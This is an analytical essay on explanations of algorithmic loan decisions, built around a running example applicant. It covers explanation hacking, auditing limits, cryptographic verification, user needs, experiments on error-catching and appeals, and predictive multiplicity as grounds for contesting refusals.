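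Ana would have got the loan if her income had been 33, if her debt had been 4, or if she had lived at her address for 8 years. All three statements are true, and the lender may send her only one. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) warn in *Explanation Hacking* that this kind of advice invites "explanation hacking", their term for choosing, from several true explanations, the one that serves the giver. The name recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one with the most convenient result.

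A lender that wants to avoid trouble would give Ana the explanation about income. Mentioning the debt would point her to the mistake in her file, and mentioning the years might make her ask why moving house should count against anyone. An income of 33 raises neither problem. She stated her income herself, most people think a lender should consider it, and the advice implies that the next step is up to her.

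Nobody at the lender would have to lie or even know about the mistake. Suppose its staff have noticed that applicants often dispute debts, which come from a credit bureau, but rarely dispute incomes, which applicants report themselves. The lender could set its software to mention debt last, and complaints would fall. It could justify this choice by using a distance measure that accounts for how much each input typically varies, since the nearest change for Ana can then be the one to her income. That method is well known, and an inspector would find that the lender had applied it correctly.

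The lender's interests don't always conflict with Ana's. If she really owed 6, paying off 2 might be her easiest way to get a loan, and a lender that wanted her business would tell her so. Their interests conflict most when the decision is wrong, which is also when she most needs the explanation as evidence.

Other parties may also have reasons to prefer one explanation. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* proposes a platform that would fund explanations by pairing them with targeted advertising. Such a platform could earn money by telling Ana to reduce her debt and showing her an advertisement for a consolidation loan. It would probably earn less by telling her to check her file.

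Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend explanations that aim to help people understand the decision rather than suggest feasible actions. For Ana, that could mean giving her all three counterfactuals and the figures on file, or just the rule. If a model had a hundred counterfactuals per person, someone would still have to choose which ones to show.

Besides the danger of selection, an explanation can look harmless even when the system is harmful. Popoola and Sheppard therefore conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model treats people fairly.

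### What one person can check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the refused applicant to someone whom a bouncer turns away from a club. Suppose the bouncer rejects people because of their skin colour but tells this person that the club doesn't allow trainers. The person can confirm that they are wearing trainers but not that the club turns away everyone who wears them, because they see only their own case.

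Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the same limit applies to a remote system that gives one decision and one explanation. The user can check that the stated reason is true of her and consistent with the outcome, but she can't check that the system follows it in other cases. Ana can still catch a false fact about herself, so the limit matters more to someone whose file is accurate but who suspects the lender's real reason was her sex or nationality.

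People usually expose a bouncer who discriminates by sending several testers who differ only in the suspect characteristic. Comparing many explanations can also expose false ones. If the lender tells Ana that an income of 33 would have been enough, and then refuses someone with that income whose other figures match hers, it has contradicted itself. But Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer who compared several explanations had little chance of finding such a contradiction in practice.

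### What many people can check together

Refused applicants could pool their decisions and explanations, perhaps with help from a charity. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many cases such a group would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule g that should match the real model f for everyone in a region R around the person. The error of one explanation is

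Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

which is the share of people in the region for whom the simple rule gives the wrong decision. The auditor wants to know what fraction of all explanations have an error above some limit γ (gamma).

The auditor can only estimate an explanation's error from other people who fall in its region, so the number of cases needed depends on λ (lambda), the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this number grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, for any auditor there is some combination of model and explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also describe an audit that works with about 1/(λγ²ε²) cases, where ε (epsilon) is the permitted relative error in applying the limit γ. If the smallest region covers one applicant in a thousand and both γ and ε are 0.1, this audit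 needs about ten million cases, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an artificial example with d inputs in which a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, as in the German credit records, that share is less than one person in a billion. The example is an extreme case and doesn't show how serious the problem is for real loans. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think some explanations of data with few inputs can be audited, and their framework does not cover Shapley values.

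They conclude that a group of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. A single clear contradiction is still enough to prove that an explanation is false, and a group that compares files may discover that the same credit bureau made the same mistake in all of them. But the group can't conclude from a lack of contradictions that the explanations are sound. Even an auditor with enough cases would learn only that the explanations match the model, and a selectively chosen explanation can match it too.

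An audit takes far less work when the model's owner is honest. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) assumes that the owner answers truthfully and has agreed on an explanation method with the auditor beforehand. The auditor then needs only one counterfactual to find out whether a linear model uses a particular input, provided it is the nearest one by straight-line distance.

Ana's case shows why. Her nearest counterfactual by that distance changes her income, debt and years at her address in the ratio 2 : −3 : 1, which matches the weights in the lender's rule. An input that the rule ignored would not change. The counterfactual with an income of 33 reveals much less, because it leaves out debt, which also matters. So the choice of distance can determine whether a true explanation reveals the rule or hides most of it, and a lender with a secret model has a reason to choose a distance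 that hides it.

Other explanations help less. An explanation that describes a region of inputs where the decision stays the same gives the auditor, in the worst case, no more information than the decision itself, although such explanations did reduce the number of queries in experiments. The auditor can also test the system without explanations by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differ in one input. If that input changes the decision in 1% of such pairs, about 300 random pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one pair with different decisions.

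### Taking the choice away from the lender

A regulator could fix the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group in advance, so that the lender couldn't pick a different method for each awkward case. Bordt and colleagues would object that no choice is uniquely correct, but accounting standards are also partly arbitrary, and they still stop each company from choosing the rules that make it look best. The lender would still choose the model, which determines much of the explanations' content. In 2026 Sovrano and colleagues were still rating rival methods against the European Union's AI Act, which suggests that the Act had not specified one.

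Someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP result is challenging an approximation of the model, so Leonelli wants to set the reasoning itself in advance. Experts, legal authorities or auditors would draw up a network of the relevant facts and the probabilities that connect them before the system decides anything. A language model would read the documents, but the network would do the reasoning, and an affected person could dispute a particular link in it. However, a badly designed network would be just as binding as a good one. The idea was still a research proposal in 2026, and Leonelli says translating ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

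Huang and Grote suggest giving affected people some of the choice over explanations. They consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data, and propose letting people test counterfactuals of their own a limited number of times. Ana could enter her true figures, including the debt of 4. If the system approved her, she would know that the lender had used different figures. She would still have to trust that the system she tested was the one that had refused her.

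An independent body could have access to the model itself. Bordt and colleagues advise a body that can submit test cases to ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. With the source code and training data, it could also check that the lender ran its explanation method properly, or retrain the model and see what changes. It still couldn't show that one explanation was the correct one, and it might not have enough staff for the work. Tests on invented applicants also wouldn't reveal the stranger's debt in Ana's file. Courts already order access in individual cases, as in Idaho, though the plaintiffs there needed costly experts to make use of it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave to further research which kinds of access a regular auditor would need.

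Cryptography makes it possible to check an explanation while the model stays secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the lender first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. If the lender later substitutes another model, the string no longer matches. With each decision, the lender sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without disclosing the secret data behind it. Here it shows that the committed model produced the decision and that the lender ran LIME on that model with the agreed settings. LIME relies on random samples, so the lender and the applicant each contribute a random number to prevent the lender from redrawing samples until it likes the result.

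In tests on three standard datasets, the lender took up to about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant took about 0.12 seconds to check it. A version that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes, but it avoids the uninformative result that LIME gives when every altered copy of an application is refused. The tests used tiny neural networks, with two layers of 16 units each, and *ExpProof* describes a research prototype that no lender uses.

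The proof does not cover how the lender trained the model, so a biased model can pass. It shows that the lender did not change the settings for a particular applicant, but not that the settings were sensible. But the applicant cannot check the proof without the data that went into the model, so a lender using this system would have to show Ana the debt of 6.

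## What different people need from an explanation and how they respond to it

A regulator's engineers could use a cryptographic proof that the lender ran LIME on the right model, but Ana could not. She would see that the debt of 6 in her file is wrong, which the engineers could not tell from the figure alone. So a faithful and honestly chosen explanation can still fail if the person who gets it lacks the knowledge to use it or wanted to know something else.

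### Sorting people by job or by expertise

Designers often plan for these differences by sorting people into roles. Zednik adopts a 2018 scheme by Tomsett and colleagues and applies it to a bank's loan system. Creators build and maintain the system. Operators, such as bank tellers, enter applicants' details and read the output, and executors in the back office use that output to accept or refuse applications. The applicants are decision-subjects, and the past borrowers whose records trained the model are data-subjects. Examiners check that the system complies with the law. In Zednik's account, each role requires different knowledge. A teller has to know what to enter under income, date of birth and address, and which output to pass on. An engineer has to find and adjust the internal variables that turn those entries into a risk figure.

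Other schemes rank people by expertise, usually from novice to expert in machine learning. Suresh and colleagues think both approaches are too coarse. A role can group people who have little in common. One scheme's category of model "consumers", for example, would include both a doctor and her patient. People also learn on the job, so their needs change while their role stays the same. The knowledge a role requires also depends on how the role is defined. In Zednik's example, a teller needs to know only the data fields to do the job as the bank defines it, but a teller who is supposed to stop wrong refusals has to know much more.

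Ranking people by expertise puts everyone without technical training at the bottom, whatever else they know. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews with medical practitioners who wanted a primer on AI. These practitioners already knew from other clinical technology that the AI's results would be imperfect, and they could suggest cases to test it on. Both approaches also infer what people need from the category they are put in. Researchers have mostly treated finding a model's faults as a job for developers, although the people who suffer from a fault are often the first to notice it.

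### Knowledge and needs

Suresh and colleagues describe what people know separately from what they need, and distinguish three types of knowledge. People acquire formal knowledge, such as the theories in textbooks, through long education. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, and people learn it by practice. Personal knowledge comes from experience and belonging to a culture, and is hard to write down.

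Each type can concern machine learning, the data domain (the field the data come from, such as medicine or lending) or the milieu. The milieu covers the physical surroundings and the wider society, including its history of discrimination. To test the framework, Suresh and colleagues applied it to 58 papers on making models interpretable. At least two of them read each paper and recorded what knowledge and needs it discussed. The table gives a lending example for each combination of type and area, with the number of papers that mentioned people with that kind of knowledge.

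| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training a model (15) | Using standard modelling software (23) | Knowing which settings tend to work (2) |
| Data domain | Theories of credit risk (19) | Reading credit files (17) | Having struggled with a debt (12) |
| Milieu | Research on housing discrimination (4) | Familiarity with everyday AI products (10) | Having grown up in a poor neighbourhood (13) |

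People's needs from an explanation have three levels. The highest level consists of two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. People can't achieve these goals directly, so they work towards them through seven objectives, which they pursue through five more immediate tasks.

| Level | Need | Papers out of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Understand the model | 16 |
| Goal | Build trust in the model | 26 |
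| Objective | Debug or improve the model | 21 |
| Objective | Ensure that it complies with standards or regulations | 17 |
| Objective | Work out how to act on its output | 13 |
| Objective | Justify actions based on its output | 21 |
| Objective | Find out how one's own data are used | 6 |
| Objective | Learn about the field | 10 |
| Objective | Contest a decision | 7 |
| Task | Assess how reliable one prediction is | 5 |
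| Task | Detect mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour | 8 |
| Task | Find out what information the model uses | 6 |
| Task | Find out how different factors influence the output | 11 |
| Task | Learn the model's strengths and limitations | 5 |

One task can serve several objectives. A loan officer might assess the reliability of Ana's score to decide whether to follow it, and Ana might assess its reliability to show that the officer shouldn't have followed it.

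The five tasks all concern what the model does, not why anyone wanted it to do that. The list therefore omits the reasons that Kolářová and Schmude think affected people need. Without those reasons, it is hard to tell whether a rule is arbitrary.

### Four people question one lender

Ana has no training in machine learning or finance, but she is the only person in the process with the personal knowledge that she owes 4. Her objective is to contest the refusal, and her task is to find out what information the lender used. A list of the three figures in her file would be enough. A chart of Shapley values would add little, because she can't judge whether a share of −3 or −9 for debt is right.

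The loan officer has instrumental knowledge of lending. He has read thousands of credit files and may have Ana's bank letter in front of him. He has to decide how much weight to give her score and then justify the decision to her. Knowing where the system tends to go wrong would help him weigh the score. If he knew, for instance, that the credit bureau sometimes mixes up people with the same surname, he would have a reason to compare the recorded debt with the letter. In interviews that Suresh and colleagues cite, doctors also consistently wanted to know a tool's specific limitations so that they could allow for them.

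A regulator has formal knowledge of lending law and statistics and wants to know whether the lender complies with regulations. Ana's case alone would be of little use to the regulator. The lender's rule gives a score of 44 for a recorded debt of 6, so the case would show that the system worked as designed. The regulator needs the rule, its error rates for different groups, and evidence of how the lender checks its data.

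Suppose a tenants' group suspects that the lender penalises people who have to move often. Under the toy rule, an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 4 scores 50 points and gets the loan after two years at an address, but scores 49 and is refused after one year. The members know from experience that many of them move because landlords raise the rent. The group wants to find out how the number of years at an address affects the score, and how many refusals depend on it.

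The tenants' group and the regulator might not agree on what counts as an error. The regulator may consider it an error to refuse someone who would have repaid. The tenants may object to every refusal caused by a forced move, even if people who move a lot do default more often. Suresh and colleagues draw on feminist standpoint theory to argue similarly that what people see as an error or a harm can depend on their own experience.

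Suresh and colleagues give a related example of a man who is refused a mortgage and lives in a redlined neighbourhood, one that American lenders historically refused to serve, usually because Black people lived there. Telling him that $3,000 more income would have been enough makes him responsible for changing. They think evidence of discriminatory or arbitrary treatment would better help him challenge the refusal. They also consider an explanation of a loan system incomplete if it ignores how policies such as redlining shaped the data. A refusal letter is unlikely to include all this, partly because lenders have little reason to volunteer it. A campaign group that includes a historian or housing researcher is a more likely source.

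These four people's needs overlap. Ana and the loan officer could both use the figures on file and where they came from, while the regulator and the tenants could both use the rule and statistics on whom it refuses. If the lender gave each pair the other's information, the explanations would be accurate, but none of the four could do what they set out to do.

### What interpretability research studied

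In the 58 papers, researchers wrote most often about people who can build or use models, or who have professional knowledge of the field. Only four papers mentioned people with formal knowledge of the wider society, and only seven discussed contesting a decision. The papers on contesting decisions, or on finding out how one's data are used, mainly argued on legal grounds that people need these things, and few offered a method for providing them.

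The sample has limits. Suresh and colleagues left out papers that presented a new technique without discussing who would use it, so the field as a whole probably paid even less attention to users. They had also built the framework partly from papers in the sample, so it is less surprising that the framework fits them. The papers date from 2020 or earlier. Several works on contestation have appeared since, including those by Freiesleben and colleagues and by Huang and Grote, so the gap has narrowed, at least in theory.

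A few needs, such as persuading the user, did not fit the framework. Suresh and colleagues left persuasion out because it is a need of the company that deploys the system, imposed on the person receiving the explanation. The distinction is sound but harder to maintain for trust, the most common goal in the sample. A company that wants people to trust its model may be satisfied with an explanation that persuades them, whether or not the model deserves their trust.

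The framework can describe what someone needs from an explanation, but only experiments on people can show whether an explanation designed for that need works. In the papers Suresh and colleagues read, the most common way to evaluate a technique was to examine sample outputs, without involving people. The next most common was to give online workers a substitute task, such as guessing what a model would predict. Suresh and colleagues cite evidence from Buçinca and colleagues that such tasks are misleading because they require participants to pay attention to the explanation, which people might not do when making their own decisions. Studies in which professionals do realistic work are more informative but rarer.

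### Whether explanations help operators catch errors

A clerk who sees why the system refused Ana may notice the mistake, or he may find the reason so sensible that he stops looking. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring experiment that tested whether explanations help people spot wrong outputs.

In one study, 218 people assessed six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. For each applicant, they saw a CV and a computer's estimate of how well the person suited the job, from 0 to 100%, and then gave their own rating on the same scale. Three of the estimates were accurate, judging by earlier ratings from six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

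Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the estimate. When the estimate was wrong, the chart was wrong too, and participants could have discovered this from the CV. One chart showed an applicant's grade and English as disadvantages, although the CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such contradictions to help participants notice the wrong estimates.

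Participants' own ratings differed from the wrong estimates by about 27 points on average, compared with 15 points for the accurate ones. The charts made little difference when the estimates were right. When the estimates were wrong, participants who had charts stayed closer to them than participants who had none, which was the opposite of what was expected. This effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the wrong estimates. Since those estimates were all too low, staying close to them would usually have hurt the applicant.

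Participants with charts rated their understanding of the system at 3.04 on a five-point scale, against 2.58 for the others, yet they were no more surprised by the wrong estimates. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that a feeling of understanding may be enough to make people follow an output, or that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is trustworthy. Design may also contribute. Suresh and colleagues cite researchers who argue that a clean, minimalist style makes data graphics look authoritative. The experiment doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

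The study by Hunsicker and colleagues tested only one kind of chart, with errors that were large and always in the same direction. About 40% of the participants had experience as recruiters, but accounting for this did not change the main results. The finding about charts and wrong estimates came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. It agrees with at least four earlier experiments that Hunsicker and colleagues cite, in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Other experiments, including those in the study that introduced LIME, found that explanations helped.

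A much larger body of evidence looks more favourable. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as language models. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. The gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

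This result is weaker evidence about error-catching than it may seem. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways, and they made many such comparisons without correcting for how many they made. They excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so a scoring system like the toy lender's would not have qualified. They also measured overall performance, which includes speed and creative quality as well as accuracy.

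Explanations can help people make more correct decisions overall even as they catch fewer of the system's errors. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 loan decisions right. Without explanations, a clerk follows 80 of the 90 right outputs and overrules 4 of the 10 wrong ones, so he makes 84 correct decisions. Explanations make him more accepting, so he follows 88 of the right outputs and overrules only 2 of the wrong ones. He now makes 90 correct decisions but accepts 8 of the system's errors instead of 6. An employer would be pleased with the higher accuracy, but the clerk is now less likely to catch an error like the one in Ana's file.

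Vaccaro and colleagues also compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Across the 171 results that allowed this comparison, the combination did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. Their 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, had found a loss of 0.23. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), summarising the earlier work, reports that the losses occurred mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. In one case the person and the AI together were right 69% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

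Operators also reject good outputs. Participants in the hiring experiment moved 15 points away from accurate estimates, which would have made their decisions worse. Teaching a clerk only to distrust the system could therefore lead to more wrong decisions.

These averages don't show whether a clerk could help Ana. A clerk with her bank letter can see that the debt in her file belongs to a stranger, which the toy lender's model can't detect, however accurate it is. The staff who reconsidered budgets in Idaho had the same kind of advantage. A human check is most likely to help when the person checking has relevant information the system lacks, and an explanation can help by showing where that information matters.

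### Fewer appeals, but from whom?

For affected people, challenging the decision is the equivalent of overruling an output. ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (November 2026) described an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), another how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third received no explanation.

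Process and outcome explanations both raised trust. On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. Both figures are slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants who received explanations still leaned towards appealing on average.

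The release doesn't identify the paper or a journal, and it gives no standard deviations, so readers can't compare the size of these effects with those in other experiments. Participants also only imagined losing. Someone facing a real judgment has more at stake, has to pay for an appeal, and may have a lawyer who decides whether an appeal is worth trying. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how explanations change people's attitudes than of how many appeals a court would receive.

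According to the release, explanations increased trust because they made the process seem fairer, and a feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link. This fits Rebera and colleagues' argument that people need others to treat them in certain ways as well as give them reasons. But courts can show respect to someone whose case they have decided wrongly. If respect is what makes people less inclined to appeal, explanations will deter people with good grounds as well as people without them.

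The process explanation described in general terms how the AI works. It contained nothing about the participant's own case, so it couldn't help anyone judge whether the ruling was right. Yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the outcome explanation did (0.93 points). Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to require information about the case.

If the rulings were right, fewer appeals save the losing side money and months of worry, and give the court more time for other cases. If the rulings were wrong, fewer appeals mean that more errors stand. The average appeal rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong. A fall in the average doesn't show how many of the people who decided not to appeal were among those 100.

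| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| An explanation that only reassures | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| An explanation that helps people judge the ruling | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter, but with the first, ten fewer people challenge a wrong ruling, while with the second, twenty more do. An explanation supports accountability if it widens the gap between the rates at which people appeal against wrong and right decisions. The change in the total number of appeals is a separate matter, and it should concern people trying to prevent harm less than it concerns the court's administrators.

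The Dublin release doesn't say whether the imagined ruling was right, and it reports no separate results for right and wrong rulings. Hunsicker and colleagues did separate right from wrong outputs, but their participants were making decisions about other people. Researchers could use the same design to study appeals by giving half of the participants a ruling that relied on a fact they knew to be false, then testing whether an explanation made those participants in particular more likely to appeal. Without such a comparison, lower willingness to appeal is poor evidence that explanations work, and an organisation that has made a mistake might welcome it because the mistake is less likely to be challenged.

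### Designs that could help people notice errors

In the hiring experiment, people caught errors mostly when an estimate clashed with what they expected. This surprise statistically accounted for all of the effect of wrong estimates on trust, and for a little under half of their effect on how far people moved away from the estimate. Anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen, may explain part of the rest. Both findings suggest asking a loan officer to record his own view of the application before he sees the score. He could then compare the two, and the score could not influence his first impression. Hunsicker and colleagues did not test this, as their participants could read the CV first but gave a rating only after seeing the estimate.

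Hunsicker and colleagues recommend that explanations also indicate how reliable an output is, and that organisations tell users about a system's capabilities and limitations before they start work. They cite Buçinca and colleagues for the broader idea of getting people to think more about the output, the task and the consequences of their decision. A warning that one debt in Ana's file has a doubtful match with her name would prompt this thinking when it is needed, while a general reminder to be careful, repeated on every application, would probably soon lose its effect.

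People and AI can also divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that they did better together when they handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone (p = 0.005) and with whichever of the two was better alone (p = 0.031). This result was also exploratory, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement. But the approach suits a lender well, because the model could calculate the score while the loan officer checked the recorded figures against documents. He has information the model lacks for that part of the task, and he would not need to second-guess how much weight debt deserves.

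Affected people rarely see the raw data that an operator could check. Even with a CV beside the hiring charts, participants missed contradictions. Ana has no file to consult when she opens the refusal letter, so the letter has to contain the facts she can check. A chart showing that debt lowered her score by 18 points would let her judge only whether 18 sounds reasonable. If the letter gave her recorded debt as 6 and named the credit bureau that supplied the figure, she could compare it with her bank statement.

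## What it takes to show that a decision was wrong

If the refusal letter gives Ana's debt as 6, she can see that the figure is wrong, but the lender may still have been right to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues set out what an applicant would have to prove to show that a decision was wrong, and which kinds of evidence could prove it.

### What makes a decision wrong

They hold a decision-maker to its own principles. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 for someone who would repay and 0 for someone who wouldn't. The "normatively correct" decision is to approve exactly the people for whom y = 1. Nobody knows y when Ana applies, so the most a lender could know is p(x), the true probability that someone with her data repays. The "epistemically correct" decision is to approve if

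p(x) > τ

where x is her true data and τ is the lender's threshold. The actual decision puts the model's estimate p̂ in place of p, and the data on file x̃ in place of x.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical and accurate files, 60 of them would repay, and the lender requires a chance of repayment above 70%. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, because the files support only a 60% chance, but it is normatively wrong for the 60 who would repay, none of whom can prove it at the time.

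A decision is "normatively correct" if it follows the lender's own principles, whether or not it is morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections such as that a 70% threshold is heartless, because they are looking for arguments that the lender has to accept on its own terms. Most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender that stands by its principles should concede when given proof that it has misapplied them. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that this approach fits less well when the lender would rather not find its mistake.

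They rank what an applicant might establish, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| What the applicant shows | Meaning for a loan | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative error | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Facts the model never considered |
| Epistemic error | The lender misjudged what her true data warrant | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
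| A wrong decision somewhere nearby | The model misjudges someone with similar data | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| A wrong estimate somewhere nearby | The model gives someone similar the wrong probability, perhaps without changing the decision | A LIME weight that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

If Ana's file is accurate, an epistemic error about her implies both of the weaker claims, because she belongs to her own neighbourhood. A normative error implies none of the others. The model made no mistake about the 60 people who would have repaid.

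### Errors near the applicant

An explanation seems to expose a mistake when it clashes with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the standard German credit records and searched for refusals that a very small change would have reversed. The model refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382, although a larger loan is usually harder to repay.

Most people would expect two such similar applications to get the same decision. If they are right, the model was wrong either to refuse 1,344 or to approve 1,382, but the counterfactual can't show which. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict like this guarantees a wrong decision somewhere near the applicant, but they also give an example in which the applicant's own refusal is right.

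In a slightly adapted version, each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which equals the true chance of repayment, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the lender refuses her. The refusal is correct because her true chance is also below 0.5. At 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52, enough for approval. The applicant can truthfully say that a tiny change would have got her the loan and that the two cases deserve the same answer, but the mistake is the approval at 0.26, where the true chance is still below 0.5.

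The expectation of similar treatment can also be wrong. Any cut-off separates people who are almost alike, so the toy lender would refuse someone with 49 points and approve someone with 50 even if its scores were perfect. The German credit tree was also a poor model. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everybody would have been right in about 70%.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For the same applicant, it gave loan size a positive weight, which conflicts with the rule of thumb that asking for more should not help. The conflict might come only from LIME's simplified model. Freiesleben and colleagues rule this out when the mean squared gap between the simplified and real models is smaller than the variance of that input's term in the simplified one. The conflict then proves that the real model's estimates are wrong somewhere nearby, though perhaps not by enough to change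 any decision. In the counterexample's model, an applicant at 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and the estimates wrongly fall as x rises, yet everyone within 0.1 of her gets the correct decision.

Anchors, another explanation method, looks for conditions under which a decision almost always stays the same, whatever the other inputs are. In a simpler tree trained on the German records, one such rule combined the status of the applicant's current account with a loan period above 31.5 months. The tree refused all 83 training applicants who met it. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this with a rule of thumb that people with enough savings should get even these long loans, and ten of the 83 had enough savings. If the rule of thumb is sound, the tree is wrong about those ten, but this doesn't show that it is wrong about a similar applicant with less savings.

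This result is less damaging than it looks, because the counterexample for Anchors involves an applicant whom the rule of thumb doesn't cover. If Ana should get a loan under a sound rule, then the refusal is wrong. She doesn't need an Anchor to show this, but she does need to prove that the rule is sound. Similarly, the German applicant would win his case if he could show that approving 1,382 was correct. These methods describe the model, and proving a model wrong also requires facts about the world.

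### Wrong data

Ana knows that she owes 4. With that figure, the lender's own rule gives her 50 points instead of 44, which is enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically wrong if the model is correct, the applicant can prove her true data, and the model would have decided differently on those data. That the model is correct is a strong assumption, but a lender can hardly deny it without casting doubt on every other decision it makes with the same model.

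Ana has to show that her whole corrected file would pass, because a mistake in the file doesn't by itself make the refusal wrong. If checking the file also revealed that she earns 28 and not 30, her corrected score would be 56 − 12 + 2 = 46 and the refusal would stand. She therefore needs either the rule or a way to run her true figures through the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people the data used about them and limited "what-if" access, which lets them enter other values and see the result. Ana also has to prove that the extra debt isn't hers. Her bank statement can't prove this if the debt is with another lender, and the credit bureau probably holds the records that could.

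Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system overstates her debt-to-income ratio, perhaps through a clerical error, outdated data or a wrong formula. A true counterfactual about anything other than that ratio would hide the mistake, just as "earn 3 more" would hide the one in Ana's file. Because such errors are mostly random, no method of choosing counterfactuals can reliably find them. Huang and Grote think the bank should instead ask Aisha to confirm that her record is correct. They say this guarantees that any input error will come to light, but people overlook mistakes in forms. Confirming her income and debts also wouldn't expose a wrong formula unless the bank showed her the ratio it had calculated.

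### When equally good models disagree

Even with accurate data, the lender's model might have misjudged Ana. Retraining it with a different random seed or slightly different settings could produce a model that is just as accurate overall but decides some cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call a collection of such models a Rashomon set. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) asks what could justify denying someone parole on one model's prediction when an equally good model supports the opposite decision.

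Freiesleben and colleagues turn the disagreement into a number. The lender draws models at random from the same development process, keeps to the same standard of performance, and counts how many would approve the applicant. The smaller of the two shares is

θ̂ = min(share that approve, share that refuse)

If 38 of 100 models approve Ana, θ̂ is 0.38. This estimates a lower bound on the probability that a model drawn in this way gets her case wrong. The 62 models that refuse her are wrong if approval is correct, and the 38 that approve her are wrong if refusal is correct. The estimated probability of error is therefore at least 0.38 whichever decision is correct.

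But the lender used one model, and that model refused her. The bound does not mean that there is a 38% chance that this refusal was wrong. If 62 models had approved Ana and 38 had refused her, the bound would still be 0.38, although she would have a much better argument. To estimate the chance that the refusal was wrong, the lender would need to know how often applicants with a similar split among the models repay. Its repayment records could help, but they cover only people it lent to.

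Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the evidence that can warrant a reversal, unless the lender has good reason to think its model is better than the others. This seems too strong for a split of 38 to 62, because most of the models give the same result as the lender's. The split does show that the refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice by the lender. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) concludes more modestly that someone in Ana's position may have grounds to question the decision.

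The same split can arise in different ways. If the threshold is 70% and all the models put Ana's chance of repaying between 68% and 72%, they agree about her and she is a borderline case. If their estimates range from 30% to 95%, the lender doesn't know what kind of borrower she is and has much more reason to find out before refusing her.

A low number is not always reassuring. A hundred models given the same incorrect debt of 6 can agree perfectly and all be wrong, which is why the theorem assumes accurate data. The number also depends on how the lender builds the set of models. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same statistic the "conflict ratio". They simulated data in which half of the cases were toss-ups. They missed much of the conflict when they trained 10,000 models on identical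 data, but found most of it with 200 models trained on different random samples. A lender that wanted a low number could therefore train thousands of nearly identical models and truthfully report that they agreed.

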